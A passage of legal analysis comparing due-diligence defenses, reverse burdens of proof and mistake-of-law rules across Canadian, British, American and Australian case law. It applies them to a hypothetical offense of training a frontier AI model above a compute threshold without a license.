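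These offenses resemble strict liability because the prosecution does not have to prove that the company was at fault. However, it must first prove that the associated person committed bribery or fraud, with the guilty mind that those crimes require. If a similar AI offense punished companies for failing to prevent their staff from knowingly training above the threshold without a license, the example firm would be innocent even if it had no procedures, since nobody there knew the true total. The offense would work better where a research team or contractor hides an oversized run from the board. A legislature could enact both offenses, but a failure-to-prevent offense is a poor substitute for a rule about careless counting.

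Business groups have disagreed about how to word the defense, although the wording matters less than this structure. In the responses collected in *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts*, the Confederation of British Industry told the Law Commission that it would have much preferred a due-diligence defense in the Bribery Act. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales preferred "adequate procedures" because, in its view, that phrase suggests continuing controls, whereas "due diligence" also describes a one-time investigation before a takeover.

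### The Law Commission's attempt to fill the gap

In 2010 the Law Commission provisionally proposed a rule close to Canada's. It would let English courts apply a due-diligence defense to any statutory offense that did not require proof of fault, and the defendant would have to prove the defense.

The commission reasoned that courts applied the presumption of mens rea unpredictably. When they applied it to a large company, the prosecution had to prove that a director or someone equivalent had the guilty mind, which was often nearly impossible. Yet judges had no other way to protect careful defendants. A due-diligence defense would protect them without making it as easy for careless companies to avoid conviction. The commission thought that possibly hundreds of older offenses lacked such a defense.

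It also called the demand for "all" precautions and "all" diligence a counsel of perfection, and suggested that defendants should have to show only due diligence in all the circumstances. Trading standards officers, who enforce consumer law for local councils, mostly wanted to keep "all" because courts had already settled what it meant. They had a point, since even the food lawyers, who wanted to drop the word, acknowledged that under *Enfield v. Argos* (2008) a defendant does not lose merely because the prosecutor can think of one more precaution.

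Many respondents supported a wider defense in principle but disliked leaving it to judges. The City of London Law Society and the Confederation of British Industry wanted the defense to apply automatically unless Parliament excluded it. Ivan Krolick, another respondent, wrote that a defense either exists or does not: "It should not depend on what the judge ate for breakfast!" The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, thought companies would not know what the law required of them until a court ruled.

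Some regulators opposed the idea itself. Trading Standards South East argued that few offenses lacked a defense, and that Parliament had meant to leave those few without one. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, warned that a provider can easily present a compelling account of its diligence "that does not reflect what actually happens in their organisation." The Association of Chief Trading Standards Officers said its members could seize evidence of an offense but not evidence about a possible defense, and it wanted companies to disclose the latter before a prosecution began. An AI regulator would need the same disclosure, because otherwise it might not see the firm's evidence of care until trial.

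The Food Law Group worried that due-diligence defenses make trials expensive. It described the trial of a supermarket over five packets of bacon that had passed their use-by date. The maximum fine was £10,000, but the trial took a week, with about one day for the prosecution and four for the defense, and probably cost more than ten times that amount. The group observed that the better a company's system is, the longer it takes to go through the system's records in court. This objection is weaker for frontier AI, where prosecutions would be rare.

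Parliament has not given courts the power. According to the Law Commission's project page for *Criminal Liability in Regulatory Contexts*, the government adopted some of the regulatory proposals through guidance to its departments, and the proposals on corporate liability are on hold.

### The nearest American rules

The closest American equivalent is section 2.07(5) of the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute published the code in 1962 as a draft that state legislatures could adopt. Section 2.07(5) gives a corporation a defense to many of the crimes its employees commit if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that the "high managerial agent" responsible for supervising the relevant activity used due diligence to prevent the offense.

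Under this rule, courts examine the care taken by a particular manager, whereas under *Tesco* they examine the care taken by the people who control the company. If the example firm's head of training supervised compute and carelessly approved the faulty meter, the firm would probably lose, even if its board had been diligent. The defense is also unavailable for offenses where the legislature has imposed absolute liability or whose purpose is plainly inconsistent with the defense. The rule therefore offers less protection than Dickson's rule when a statute is silent about fault.

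Federal courts have not adopted even this much. They generally hold a corporation responsible for crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel purchasing agent in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local business association. A federal appeals court upheld the company's antitrust conviction even though the agent's managers had told him not to take part in the boycott.

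Individual executives have one narrow defense, which the Supreme Court described in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. Two months after the letter, they found evidence of rodents there again. Acme pleaded guilty to violating the federal food and drug statute. Park went to trial and argued that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $250.

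The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. The prosecution had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so, but not that he knew about the violation or took part in it. An executive can argue in defense that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. If he produces evidence of this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power.

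That burden is lighter than the Canadian one, but the defense covers much less. Under *Park*, an executive who took reasonable care is still liable if he could have prevented the violation with the very high level of foresight and vigilance that the food statute requires. If Congress imposed the same kind of liability for unlicensed training, the chief executive of the example firm would have difficulty claiming he was powerless, because he could have ordered an independent count of the operations or stopped the run at any time.

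## Making the defendant prove its care

In *Sault Ste. Marie*, Dickson required the defendant to prove on the balance of probabilities that it had taken care. This is called a persuasive or legal burden. Under the lighter evidential burden, the defendant would only have to point to some evidence of care, and the prosecution would then have to disprove care beyond reasonable doubt. Four years after the decision, Canada adopted the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which made the presumption of innocence a constitutional right, and defendants began to argue that the persuasive burden violated that right.

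### The same evidence under each burden

Suppose the example firm proves that an outside engineer tested its meter, but nobody can show whether the test covered reinforcement learning. After hearing all the evidence, the judge thinks it 40% likely that the firm took all reasonable care. Under a persuasive burden, the judge must convict because 40% is less than half. If the firm bears only an evidential burden, the test is enough to raise the issue, and the judge must acquit because a 40% chance that the firm was careful leaves a reasonable doubt.

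Courts do not put a number on reasonable doubt. If it means roughly that the judge must be 95% sure of carelessness, the verdicts are as follows:

| Judge's estimate that the firm took all reasonable care | Verdict under a persuasive burden | Verdict under an evidential burden |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| 40% | Guilty | Not guilty |
| 10% | Guilty | Not guilty |
| 3% | Guilty | Guilty |

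If 100 firms came to trial with evidence as strong as the example firm's, and the judges' estimates were accurate, 40 of the firms would have been careful and 60 careless. The judges would convict all 100 if the firms bore the persuasive burden, and acquit all 100 if they bore only the evidential burden.

Which burden is better depends partly on how bad it is to punish a careful firm compared with letting a careless one go. If there is a 40% chance that the firm was careful, convicting it does less expected harm than acquitting it only if a wrongful conviction is less than 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal (60 divided by 40). A persuasive burden on the defendant in effect treats the two mistakes as equally bad, while a 95% standard for conviction treats a wrongful conviction as 19 times as bad. A long prison sentence makes a wrongful conviction much worse, so there is a case for making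 the burden depend on the punishment.

These figures unrealistically hold the evidence fixed. A firm that bears the burden of persuasion has more reason to keep good records and bring them to court, so there should be fewer cases as doubtful as this one.

### The objection and the usual replies

Dickson later stated the main objection himself. As chief justice, he held in *R. v. Whyte* (1988) that a law violates the presumption of innocence if the accused must prove some fact to avoid conviction, because a court might then convict despite a reasonable doubt about guilt. *Whyte* was a criminal case about drunk driving, and he still upheld the law as a justifiable limit on the right.

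One way to avoid the objection is to argue that carelessness is not part of the offense, so a doubt about care is not a doubt about guilt. *Sheldrake, Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof* (Glover 2006) describes a long dispute over this argument. Critics such as Glanville Williams thought the line between an offense and a defense was often just a matter of wording. On this view, the same firms deserve conviction whether a legislature bans unlicensed training and excuses the careful, or bans only careless unlicensed training. The philosopher Kenneth Campbell replied that the two versions reflect different views about what the wrong is.

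Campbell's reply has some force for licensing. If a firm trains a frontier model without a license, the regulator loses its chance to check the model, however careful the firm was, so it makes sense to treat care as an excuse. But a firm that cannot prove its care may still receive a conviction it does not deserve, and after *Whyte* a Canadian court will not decide the matter on the statute's wording alone.

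Defenders of the persuasive burden therefore need a reason to accept some wrongful convictions. Dickson's main reason was that the defendant has the evidence. This is a good argument for making a firm produce its records, but an evidential burden already does that to some extent. The persuasive burden is needed only if the prosecution still could not test what the firm produced. It has become harder to argue that prosecutors in Canada can't do this since 1999, when the Supreme Court held in *Canadian Oxy Chemicals* that investigators can get search warrants for evidence about due diligence. An AI regulator with the power to inspect compute logs would be even better able to test a firm's evidence, although its inspectors might not know, as the firm's engineers would, which of many thousands of logs mattered.

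Another reply is that the defendant chose to enter a regulated field and accepted its conditions. Glover argues that courts should normally presume a persuasive burden is justifiable when someone voluntarily takes up a lawful activity that seriously endangers the public. Frontier training could fit that description, since a firm that assembles 50,000 chips does so deliberately. However, the example firm thought its run was below the threshold, so it did not knowingly accept the licensing scheme's conditions. The argument is also too broad, because a legislature could use it to defend almost any condition, including absolute liability.

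Dickson's remaining reply was that the defendant would otherwise face absolute liability, but in 1985 the Supreme Court ruled out absolute liability for any offense that carries imprisonment.

### The Canadian constitutional cases

In *Re B.C. Motor Vehicle Act* (1985), all seven judges of the Supreme Court of Canada found unconstitutional a British Columbia driving law that combined absolute liability with a prison term of seven days to six months for a first conviction. Section 7 of the Charter protects people from losing their liberty except in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice", and imprisoning someone who was not at fault violates those principles. Absolute liability does not violate section 7 by itself, so a legislature can still impose it if the only penalty is a fine. Justice Lamer thought administrative convenience could justify combining absolute liability with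 prison only in exceptional conditions such as war or an epidemic.

This ruling also weakened the case for the persuasive burden. The legislature can no longer choose absolute liability for an offense that carries a prison term, so the persuasive burden is not a concession to the defendant.

*Ellis-Don* tested the defendant's burden of proof. An elevator installer removed a barrier on the thirteenth floor of a construction site and stepped onto a wooden structure in the shaft. The structure, which had only temporary supports, gave way, and he fell to his death. Ontario prosecuted the general contractor, Ellis-Don, under a workplace safety statute with a maximum penalty of a year in prison. The company had a defense under the statute if it proved that it had taken every reasonable precaution.

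In December 1990 all three judges of the Ontario Court of Appeal held that this burden violated the presumption of innocence in section 11(d) of the Charter, and two held that Ontario had not justified the violation. Kehoe's *Ellis Don and Strict Liability for Provincial Offenses* (1991) accused the court of applying criminal law principles mechanically to a safety statute. He thought the decision might make employers less vigilant, and pointed out that the court had relied on its own earlier ruling about false advertising, which is much closer to fraud than failing to support a platform properly.

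That earlier ruling had gone to the Supreme Court as *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group*. The travel agency faced five counts of misleading advertising for offering vacations at "wholesale" prices. The maximum penalty was five years in prison and a fine of any amount the court chose. The trial judge had dismissed the charges before hearing any evidence because he thought the offense and its defense were unconstitutional.

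To use the statute's defense, an advertiser had to prove four things: that the false statement was an error, that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such errors, that it had taken reasonable measures to notify the people affected, and that it had done so promptly. The court struck down the two notification requirements because an advertiser who had been entirely careful could still be convicted, and imprisoned, for correcting the error too late. All nine judges agreed on this, and also that carelessness is enough fault for an offense of this kind, so the prosecution did not have to prove that the company knew its advertisements were false.

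They disagreed about the burden of proof. The votes in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group Inc. and Chedore* (1991) were:

| Judges | Does the persuasive burden violate the presumption of innocence? | Is the violation justifiable? |
|---|---|---|
| Cory, L'Heureux-Dubé | No | Yes, if there were one |
| Iacobucci, Gonthier, Stevenson | Yes | Yes |
| Lamer, Sopinka, La Forest, McLachlin | Yes | No |

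The burden survived by five votes to four, although seven of the nine judges thought it violated the presumption of innocence. Justice Cory argued that the presumption means something different for regulatory offenses, because a conviction implies only that the defendant fell below a standard of care. *The Decline and Fall of the Due Diligence Defence?* (Keen, Manhas and Bouhid) quotes his view that enforcement would become "virtually impossible" if the prosecution had to prove negligence beyond reasonable doubt.

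The other seven judges turned to section 1 of the Charter, which permits reasonable limits on rights. Under the test from *R. v. Oakes* (1986), a limit must serve an important goal, be rationally connected to it, restrict the right as little as possible and not do disproportionate harm. All seven accepted that the burden met the first two requirements.

Lamer, by then chief justice, thought it failed the third, because Parliament had two milder options. It could presume carelessness from the prohibited act and let the defendant rebut the presumption by raising a reasonable doubt (an evidential burden). Or it could keep the persuasive burden and abolish the prison term. He did not think calling the offense regulatory made a difference: "Jail is jail, whatever the reason for it." Justice Iacobucci answered that an evidential burden would not work as well, because the prosecution would still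 have to prove facts that mainly the defendant knew.

The majority's answer depends on the claim that these prosecutions are hard to win, for which it had little evidence. *Is Presuming Guilt for Regulatory Offences still Constitutional but Wrong?*, written by the Ontario judge Libman some twenty years after the decision, cites a critic who found no sign that prosecutors had trouble getting convictions even under the ordinary burden of proof. Libman also notes that Parliament replaced the offense at issue in 1999. Misleading advertising is now a crime only if the advertiser acted knowingly or recklessly. The five-year maximum stayed the same, and prosecutors have won long sentences under the new law.

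This history helps the minority less than it seems to. The criminal cases since 1999 have mostly involved large-scale fraud, in which intent is easier to prove. Careless advertisers now face civil proceedings, where they can avoid a financial penalty by showing that they took care. Parliament's change moved the burden of proving care out of criminal law, but it does not show that prosecutors can prove carelessness when defendants don't bear that burden. Canada also created a criminal negligence rule for organizations in 2004, after 26 miners died in the Westray disaster. Prosecutors must prove negligence under that rule, and Libman found that it had led to few cases.

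The Supreme Court extended the result to provincial law the next year. In *Her Majesty the Queen v. Ellis-Don Limited, et al*, nine judges heard the Crown's appeal on March 31, 1992 and allowed it the same day, according to the court's docket. Robert (1993) explains in *Les défis du droit pénal de l'environnement* that *Ellis-Don* settled the question for provincial statutes and for the defense that Dickson had created. *Wholesale Travel* is still the leading case.

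### Europe and the United Kingdom

European human rights law also allows persuasive burdens within limits. Article 6(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees the presumption of innocence, and the leading case on it is *Salabiaku v. France* (1988). Amosi Salabiaku collected a trunk at a Paris airport, expecting food from a relative, and customs officers found ten kilograms of cannabis inside. A French appeal court gave him the benefit of the doubt on the drug-importing charge. But it upheld a customs fine of 100,000 francs, because French law presumed that anyone in possession of smuggled goods was responsible for them.

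The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. It held that states may use such presumptions within reasonable limits that take into account what is at stake for the defendant and preserve the rights of the defense. Salabiaku could have escaped liability by proving that events beyond his control had made it impossible for him to know what was in the trunk, and the French judges had considered the evidence on that point.

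British courts have applied this standard since the Human Rights Act 1998 brought the Convention into domestic law. The Act also lets them reinterpret a statute that violates the Convention. If the statute says a defendant must "prove" something, a court can read the word as imposing only an evidential burden. The House of Lords suggested doing so in *R. v. Lambert* (2001), where a man facing up to life in prison said he had not known that the bag he was caught with contained cocaine.

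*R. v. Davies* (2002) is closer to AI licensing. A jury convicted David Davies of a safety offense after a worker died at his plant hire business. Section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 required him to prove that it had not been reasonably practicable to do more than he did. The Court of Appeal upheld this as a persuasive burden. It reasoned that he had chosen to run a business that could endanger people, that he knew what precautions he had taken, and that the offense did not carry imprisonment. In 2008 Parliament undercut the last reason by making most offenses under the Act punishable by up to two years in prison, but it did not change section 40.

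A year after *Davies*, the House of Lords accepted a persuasive burden on the defendant for an offense with a ten-year maximum sentence. In *R v Johnstone (Robert Alexander)* (2003), prosecutors charged Robert Johnstone under trademark law over 519 compact discs, most of them bootleg concert recordings. The statute gave him a defense if he showed that he had reasonable grounds to believe he was not infringing a trademark.

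The judges did not need to rule on the burden of proof to decide the appeal, but Lord Nicholls explained why he thought the defendant's burden should be persuasive. He reasoned that counterfeiting is a serious problem, that traders know they need to guard against it, and that a trader can say where he got his goods while the prosecution often cannot. According to the Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal organization, the Lords also held that a more serious punishment requires more compelling reasons for the burden.

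In *Sheldrake v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2004), the House of Lords decided two appeals together and reached different results. Sheldrake had been drunk in charge of a car, an offense that carried at most three months in prison. He had a defense if he proved that he was not likely to drive. The Lords unanimously upheld this persuasive burden. Lord Carswell observed that a driver with a genuine defense could prove it quite easily, since he knew best whether he was going to drive.

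The other appeal concerned membership of a banned terrorist organization, which then carried up to ten years in prison. A member had a defense if he proved that he had joined before the ban and had taken no part in the group's activities since. By three votes to two, the Lords reduced this to an evidential burden. Lord Bingham thought the offense could catch people who had done nothing blameworthy, and that they would find it almost impossible to prove they had stayed inactive, because terrorist groups do not keep minutes that could be used as evidence.

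The maximum sentence in *Johnstone* was also ten years, so sentence length cannot explain the difference. The Lords seem to have cared at least as much about whether an innocent defendant could realistically prove the defense. An AI developer is more like the trader than the inactive member, since it can keep detailed records of its training. An engineer who has left the company is in a worse position, because the records that might clear her belong to her former employer.

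### The United States and Australia

American constitutional law gives legislatures more freedom. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), Patterson had killed a man he found with his estranged wife. Under New York law, he could reduce the crime from murder to manslaughter by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that he acted under extreme emotional disturbance. The jury convicted him of murder, and the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction 5–3. The Court held that the prosecution had to prove every element of murder as the statute defined it, but did not have to disprove a separate defense that the state could have chosen not to offer.

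Under *Patterson*, Congress could probably define the offense as training above the threshold without a license and make the defendant prove due diligence. Justice Powell objected in dissent that this approach makes the burden of proof depend on how a statute is worded, so a legislature could define murder as causing a death and leave the defendant to prove that it was an accident. The majority accepted that there must be some limit but did not say what it was. The Canadian approach in *Whyte* avoids Powell's problem, but the government then has to justify every persuasive burden, even a harmless one.

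Australia's federal Criminal Code uses the lighter burden that Lamer wanted. Section 9.2 excuses a person charged with a strict liability offense who considered whether certain facts existed, formed a reasonable but mistaken belief about them, and would have acted lawfully had that belief been true. The defendant must point to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility of such a mistake, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This settles for federal offenses the question Dixon left open in *Proudman*. As in that case, the excuse is not available to a defendant who never thought about the facts.

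The code is stricter with companies. Under section 12.5, a company can rely on section 9.2 only if the employee who did the act made a reasonable mistake and the company also "proves" that it exercised due diligence to prevent the conduct. Under the code, the word "proves" places a persuasive burden on the company. An engineer who trusted the faulty meter would need only to raise a reasonable possibility that her mistake was reasonable, but the example firm would have to prove its diligence, much as it would in Canada.

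### Fines, five years and longer terms

Courts have generally been more willing to accept a persuasive burden when the possible sentence is short, but there are exceptions:

| Case | Maximum prison term at the time | What happened to the persuasive burden |
|---|---|---|
| *Davies* (2002) | None | Upheld |
| *Sheldrake* (2004), drunk in charge | 3 months | Upheld |
| *Ellis-Don* (1992) | 1 year | Upheld |
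| *Wholesale Travel* (1991) | 5 years | Upheld, 5–4 |
| *Johnstone* (2003) | 10 years | Approved |
| *Sheldrake* (2004), banned organization | 10 years | Reduced to evidential, 3–2 |
| *Lambert* (2001) | Life | Reduced to evidential |
| *Patterson* (1977) | Life | Upheld, 5–3 |

If the only penalty for unlicensed training is a fine, a persuasive burden should survive a legal challenge in all these countries. Even the *Wholesale Travel* minority would have allowed it. Dickson's comparison with absolute liability also applies here, because a Canadian legislature could impose a fine with no defense.

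A five-year maximum sentence is riskier. *Wholesale Travel* would bind a Canadian court, but it was decided by one vote, and Libman doubts that it would be decided the same way today. A British court would probably uphold the burden for a developer that had the means to record its own compute. Drafters could reduce the risk by giving companies the persuasive burden and individuals only an evidential one, as Australia does. A company cannot go to prison, and it usually controls the evidence. Libman would instead require prosecutors who want a prison sentence to say so before trial and then prove mens rea. That would protect careless engineers from prison as well as careful ones.

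For much longer prison terms, such as the 20 years in the American permit bill, the persuasive burden would probably fail in Canada. In *Oakes*, the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made people caught with drugs prove they were not trafficking, a crime punishable by life in prison. The government could argue that unlicensed training is a regulatory offense, but the constitutional scholar Peter Hogg thought that label was already "quite a stretch" for a crime with a five-year term. A British court would want very strong reasons for the persuasive burden and might well reduce it to an evidential one, at least for individuals. In the United States, the decision would rest mostly with Congress, because *Patterson* would probably allow the persuasive burden even for a 20-year term.

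## Mistakes of fact and mistakes of law about a license

The due-diligence defense covers reasonable mistakes of fact, but generally not mistakes of law. A developer may have a defense if it is reasonably wrong about how much compute it has used, but not if it counts correctly and misreads the statute, even if most lawyers would have read it the same way.

Justice Lamer drew this line in *R. v. Molis* (1980), two years after *Sault Ste. Marie*. He wrote that Dickson's defense covers care in carrying out a legal duty, not care in finding out whether the duty exists or what it means. Justice Wagner relied on that passage in *La Souveraine, Compagnie d’assurance générale v. Autorité des marchés financiers* (2013), a Supreme Court of Canada case about an unlicensed insurance broker. He also repeated four reasons for the rule, collected by the scholar Don Stuart: courts would have great trouble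 testing claims of ignorance, an excuse would encourage people not to learn the law, each person would in effect live by their own version of it, and ignorance of the law is blameworthy in itself.

### Is a license a fact?

Whether a tank is leaking is a question of fact, but whether someone has a valid license is harder to classify because it depends both on events, such as a payment or an official's letter, and on their legal effect.

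The Supreme Court of Canada has been inconsistent about whether a driver's ignorance of a driving ban is a mistake of fact or of law. In *R. v. Prue* (1979), which concerned a federal crime of driving while banned, it held that a ban under provincial law was a fact for the purposes of criminal law, so a driver who did not know about the ban could plead a mistake of fact. Three years later, in *R. v. MacDougall*, the Court called nearly the same mistake one of law. The Quebec Court of Appeal noted Stuart's view that the two decisions cannot be reconciled in a 2017 ruling excerpted on a legal blog, *Le droit canadien ne permet pas qu’un justiciable invoque, en défense à* (2026).

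*R. v. Pontes (P.)*, a 1995 Supreme Court of Canada case, concerned a British Columbia statute that banned people convicted of certain offenses from driving for a year, "automatically and without notice". A driver who had not heard of the ban could not plead due diligence, because his only defense was that he did not know the law. The Court therefore concluded that driving while banned was an absolute liability offense.

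*Pontes* suggests that not knowing about a ban is ignorance of the law if a statute imposes the ban by itself. If an official must first make a decision, whether the official has made it is closer to a question of fact. This rough rule does not fit *Prue*, but it suits AI licensing fairly well, because the statute would require a license above 10^26 FLOP and a regulator would decide whether to grant it.

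### Two renewal notices

In *Lévis (City) v. Tétreault* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada decided two appeals about people who had waited for a renewal notice. One concerned Louis Tétreault, the driver who misread the date on his license. He had some excuse for the confusion, since he had not driven for many years and newer licenses printed the expiry and payment dates separately (Supreme Court of Canada, *Appeals Heard*, 2005). Two Quebec courts had accepted his defense.

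The other defendant was a small company that had bought a vehicle in January 2001. It paid the registration fees up to March 31, 2002, and an employee of Quebec's vehicle licensing agency told it that a renewal notice would arrive about 60 days before that date. The agency mailed the notice but left out the company's apartment number, although it had the number on file, and the post office returned it. In April, police stopped the vehicle, and the company learned that its registration had lapsed.

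The company is the more sympathetic defendant because the agency caused the notice to go astray. The Supreme Court of Canada convicted both defendants anyway. Justice LeBel reasoned that diligence rests on a citizen's duty to take action to find out his obligations, and neither defendant had taken any. A defendant who never checked a date can't rely on a mistake about it, even if the mistake looks factual.

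### Fifty-six charges over one broker

La Souveraine was an Alberta insurer authorized to sell insurance in Quebec. It sold through brokers, including Flanders, a Winnipeg firm that was not registered in Quebec. In 2004 Flanders arranged a policy for GE's Canadian finance business, covering recreational vehicles at dealerships across Canada. Flanders issued a certificate to each of the 56 dealerships in Quebec.

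A competing broker complained to Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers, which asked the insurer for information in April 2005. The insurer answered on June 10 that there was no licensing issue because Flanders's client, GE, had its head office in Ontario. It enclosed a list of the Quebec dealers and invited further questions. The regulator did not reply. Flanders renewed the certificates on August 25, and in January 2006 the regulator charged the insurer with 56 counts of consenting to or authorizing sales by an unregistered firm. The minimum fine was $10,000 per count, or $560,000 in total. The law firm Siskinds objects that the regulator punished the insurer much more severely than the broker.

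The insurer first argued that it had not known Flanders was unregistered, which would have been a mistake of fact. But its own representative had testified that the insurer thought this policy did not need a Quebec license. The insurer then argued that its mistake was partly factual, because it had relied on the regulator's silence, the approval of other provinces and the deal's close ties to Ontario. Wagner answered that the insurer had those facts right but drew the wrong legal conclusion from them, so its mistake was purely one of law.

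He added that the insurer had not been careful enough anyway. It had relied only on lawyers who worked for Flanders in Manitoba, and a reasonable person would at least have consulted an independent Quebec lawyer, preferably an insurance specialist. Eight of the nine judges found the insurer guilty, although two of them would have entered one conviction instead of 56.

Together with *Lévis*, this means that a defendant must try to learn its obligations to count as diligent, but still has no defense if it tries and gets the wrong answer.

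Canadian law has one narrow exception, called officially induced error, for a defendant who considered the legal position, received reasonable but wrong advice on it from an appropriate official, and relied on that advice. The defendant must prove all of this. If the defendant succeeds, the court halts the prosecution instead of acquitting.

The company in *Lévis* relied on this exception and failed because the agency's employee had told it when to expect a notice but had not advised it about its legal duty to pay. Justice Abella dissented in *La Souveraine* because she would have extended the exception to a regulator's silence. She would have asked whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected the official to correct the defendant's mistake promptly. The regulator was by statute an information center for the financial industry. The insurer had explained its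 reasoning in a clear letter, and the regulator responded seven months later with 56 charges.

The seven-month figure somewhat overstates her case, because only eleven weeks passed between the letter and the renewals, and the insurer could not have relied on later silence. The insurer could also have sent a reminder. If eleven weeks of silence amounted to approval, an AI developer could send a new and overworked regulator a difficult technical question in the spring and start training in the summer. Still, Wagner did not really answer her point about fairness. He found it troubling that the regulator had had serious difficulty working out whether the sales were lawful, and he asked whether it was reasonable to expect companies to know the law better than the body that enforces it.

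### The faulty log, the legal opinion and the receipt

The example firm trained its model with 1.05 x 10^26 FLOP without a license. Its chances in court depend on why it thought it was acting lawfully.

Suppose, as before, that a software fault left text generation out of the firm's log, so the managers saw a total of 9.6 x 10^25. The managers made a mistake of fact, and the firm's due-diligence defense could succeed if it proved that relying on the log was reasonable.

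A recent licensing case offers such a firm some support. In *Agence du revenu du Québec c. Husseini* (2026), the Cour supérieure du Québec upheld the acquittal of Raja Husseini, who had been refused the certificate she needed from the tourism authorities to offer Montreal apartments to tourists for 31 days or less. An inspector found that her Airbnb page would still simulate a seven-night booking. Husseini had been unable to turn this feature off, but she had connected booking software that stopped anyone from completing such a reservation. She had also described the rentals as monthly and asked the city to correct the zoning classification behind the refusal. The court held that the trial judge was entitled to find these imperfect steps reasonable when taken together.

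Husseini was in a stronger position than the firm, because she knew about the gap in her system and had tried to work around it. The firm should have compared its log with a measurement that did not depend on the same software, such as the number of hours its chips had run. The missing jobs made up almost 9% of the total compute, so a comparison might well have exposed them. The firm would also have to prove that a software fault caused the omission. If an engineer had set the software to skip text generation because she thought the statute did not count it, the log would show the same 9.6 x 10^25, but the mistake would be one of law.

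*Husseini* shows that a court can easily overlook that difference. No month is longer than 31 days, so the monthly rentals she advertised required the certificate. The judge treated her wording as an imperfect precaution and did not discuss whether she had misread the rule.

Now suppose the log worked and the managers knew the total was 1.05 x 10^26, but the firm's lawyers wrongly advised that text generation did not count as training. Under *La Souveraine* the firm has no defense, because its only mistake was about the law. In *Céré* (2024), also excerpted in *Le droit canadien ne permet pas qu’un justiciable invoque, en défense à*, the Quebec Court of Appeal confirmed that a lawyer's advice is no defense to a criminal or regulatory charge. The defendant had relied on a friend who hunted, and the court reasoned that a friend's advice could hardly count for more than a lawyer's. In an earlier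 case, the same court gave one reason for the rule, which is that people could otherwise obtain immunity by collecting favorable legal opinions.

The firm that paid for legal advice knew there was a question about the count and could have avoided the risk by applying for a license. It could also have ended reinforcement learning a little more than a third early, which would have kept it under the threshold on either reading of the statute. That is the reason for the result, which may seem backward because this firm made more of an effort to comply than one that merely trusted its log.

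The firm could also have asked the regulator in writing whether generation counted, and waited for the answer. If an official had wrongly said no, the firm might have been able to plead officially induced error. A Newfoundland fisherman succeeded with this defense in *R. v. Daley* (2013), which OHS Insider summarizes. He had exceeded his license's snow crab limit after an official told him that the department would not enforce it, as it had not for several years. But Mondaq's *Less Than a Sure Thing* describes a Quebec city whose defenses of officially induced error and due diligence both failed, even though it had obtained directions from the environment ministry before working in a flood zone.

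Finally, suppose the firm counted correctly, applied for a license and received an automatic message with a reference number. Its compliance officer took this for permission, and training began. If she thought the message was the license, she was wrong about whether the regulator had made a decision, which is probably a mistake of fact. If she knew it was only a receipt but thought applying was enough, she made a mistake of law. After *Prue* and *MacDougall*, it is uncertain whether a court would classify the mistakes this way.

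The firm would probably lose in either case, because a careful reading of the message or a call to the regulator would have revealed its mistake. In *R. v. Summerfield* (2012), quoted in Alexi's *What is the standard of due diligence required for a driver*, an Ontario court rejected a driver's belief that his license was valid again because he had not made "a thorough inquiry" before driving. The firm should have waited to start the run until it had the license itself and had confirmed with the regulator that the license covered this model and this amount of compute. The firm would have a much better chance if it had checked a public register on which the regulator had mistakenly listed it as licensed.

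### Should highly technical rules be different?

*La Souveraine* left open whether Canadian courts might excuse a reasonable mistake of law about a complicated regulation. Wagner thought the purpose of protecting the public weighed strongly against a general defense of this kind, but he suggested postponing debate about a new exception. A commentary on vLex's *Regulatory Offences* took this as a sign that the Court was somewhat receptive. The Supreme Court does not appear to have returned to the question, and *Céré* shows that the old rule was still in force in Quebec eleven years after *La Souveraine*.

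An AI licensing law would be a good candidate for an exception. It would be new, so no court would have interpreted it, and competent lawyers could disagree about whether a particular computation is part of training. For a firm whose only mistake is about the law, strict liability has the same effect as absolute liability, so Dickson's objection to punishing people who are not at fault applies fully. Stuart's worry about evidence is also weaker for companies than for drivers. A legal opinion written before the run shows what the firm believed and why, and judges are better at assessing legal arguments than compute logs.

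Opinion shopping is a more serious danger. A firm could consult five lawyers and show the court only the opinion it liked, since the others would normally be confidential. Firms near the threshold would also have a reason to look for ambiguities in the statute, because an arguable reading would protect them almost as well as a correct one.

Even critics of the strict rule would probably not excuse a frontier developer. The Quebec scholar Hugues Parent would excuse only unforeseeable mistakes, so he would not excuse mistakes about an activity that requires special knowledge. His example is a professional fisherman who does not know the rules on immature lobsters. *L’évolution à la pièce de la défense d’erreur de droit* (Roy 2009) contrasts Canada's piecemeal approach with the French criminal code, which excuses people who could not have avoided their mistake of law. A developer can usually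 avoid such a mistake if it can ask the regulator before it starts training.

That argument assumes the regulator answers questions. A licensing statute could list the operations that count toward the threshold, require the regulator to answer written questions within a fixed time, and protect firms that follow the answers. This would deal with most of Abella's complaint without treating the regulator's silence as permission. Drafters who also wanted to excuse reasonable mistakes of law would have to do so expressly. The model offense excuses a defendant that took "all reasonable care to avoid committing the offense". A Canadian court would probably interpret those words as Lamer interpreted Dickson's defense, to cover care in obeying the rule but not care in working out what it means.

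## What courts accept as reasonable care

A defendant that made no mistake of law must still prove that it took reasonable care. Under the test Canadian courts use from *Sault Ste. Marie*, the defendant must have had a proper system for preventing the offense and taken reasonable steps to make sure the system worked. The court compares the defendant with a reasonable person in the same line of work. Ronda Vanderhoek explains in a chapter of Ingelson's *Environment in the Courtroom* that the test does not require perfection or every imaginable precaution.

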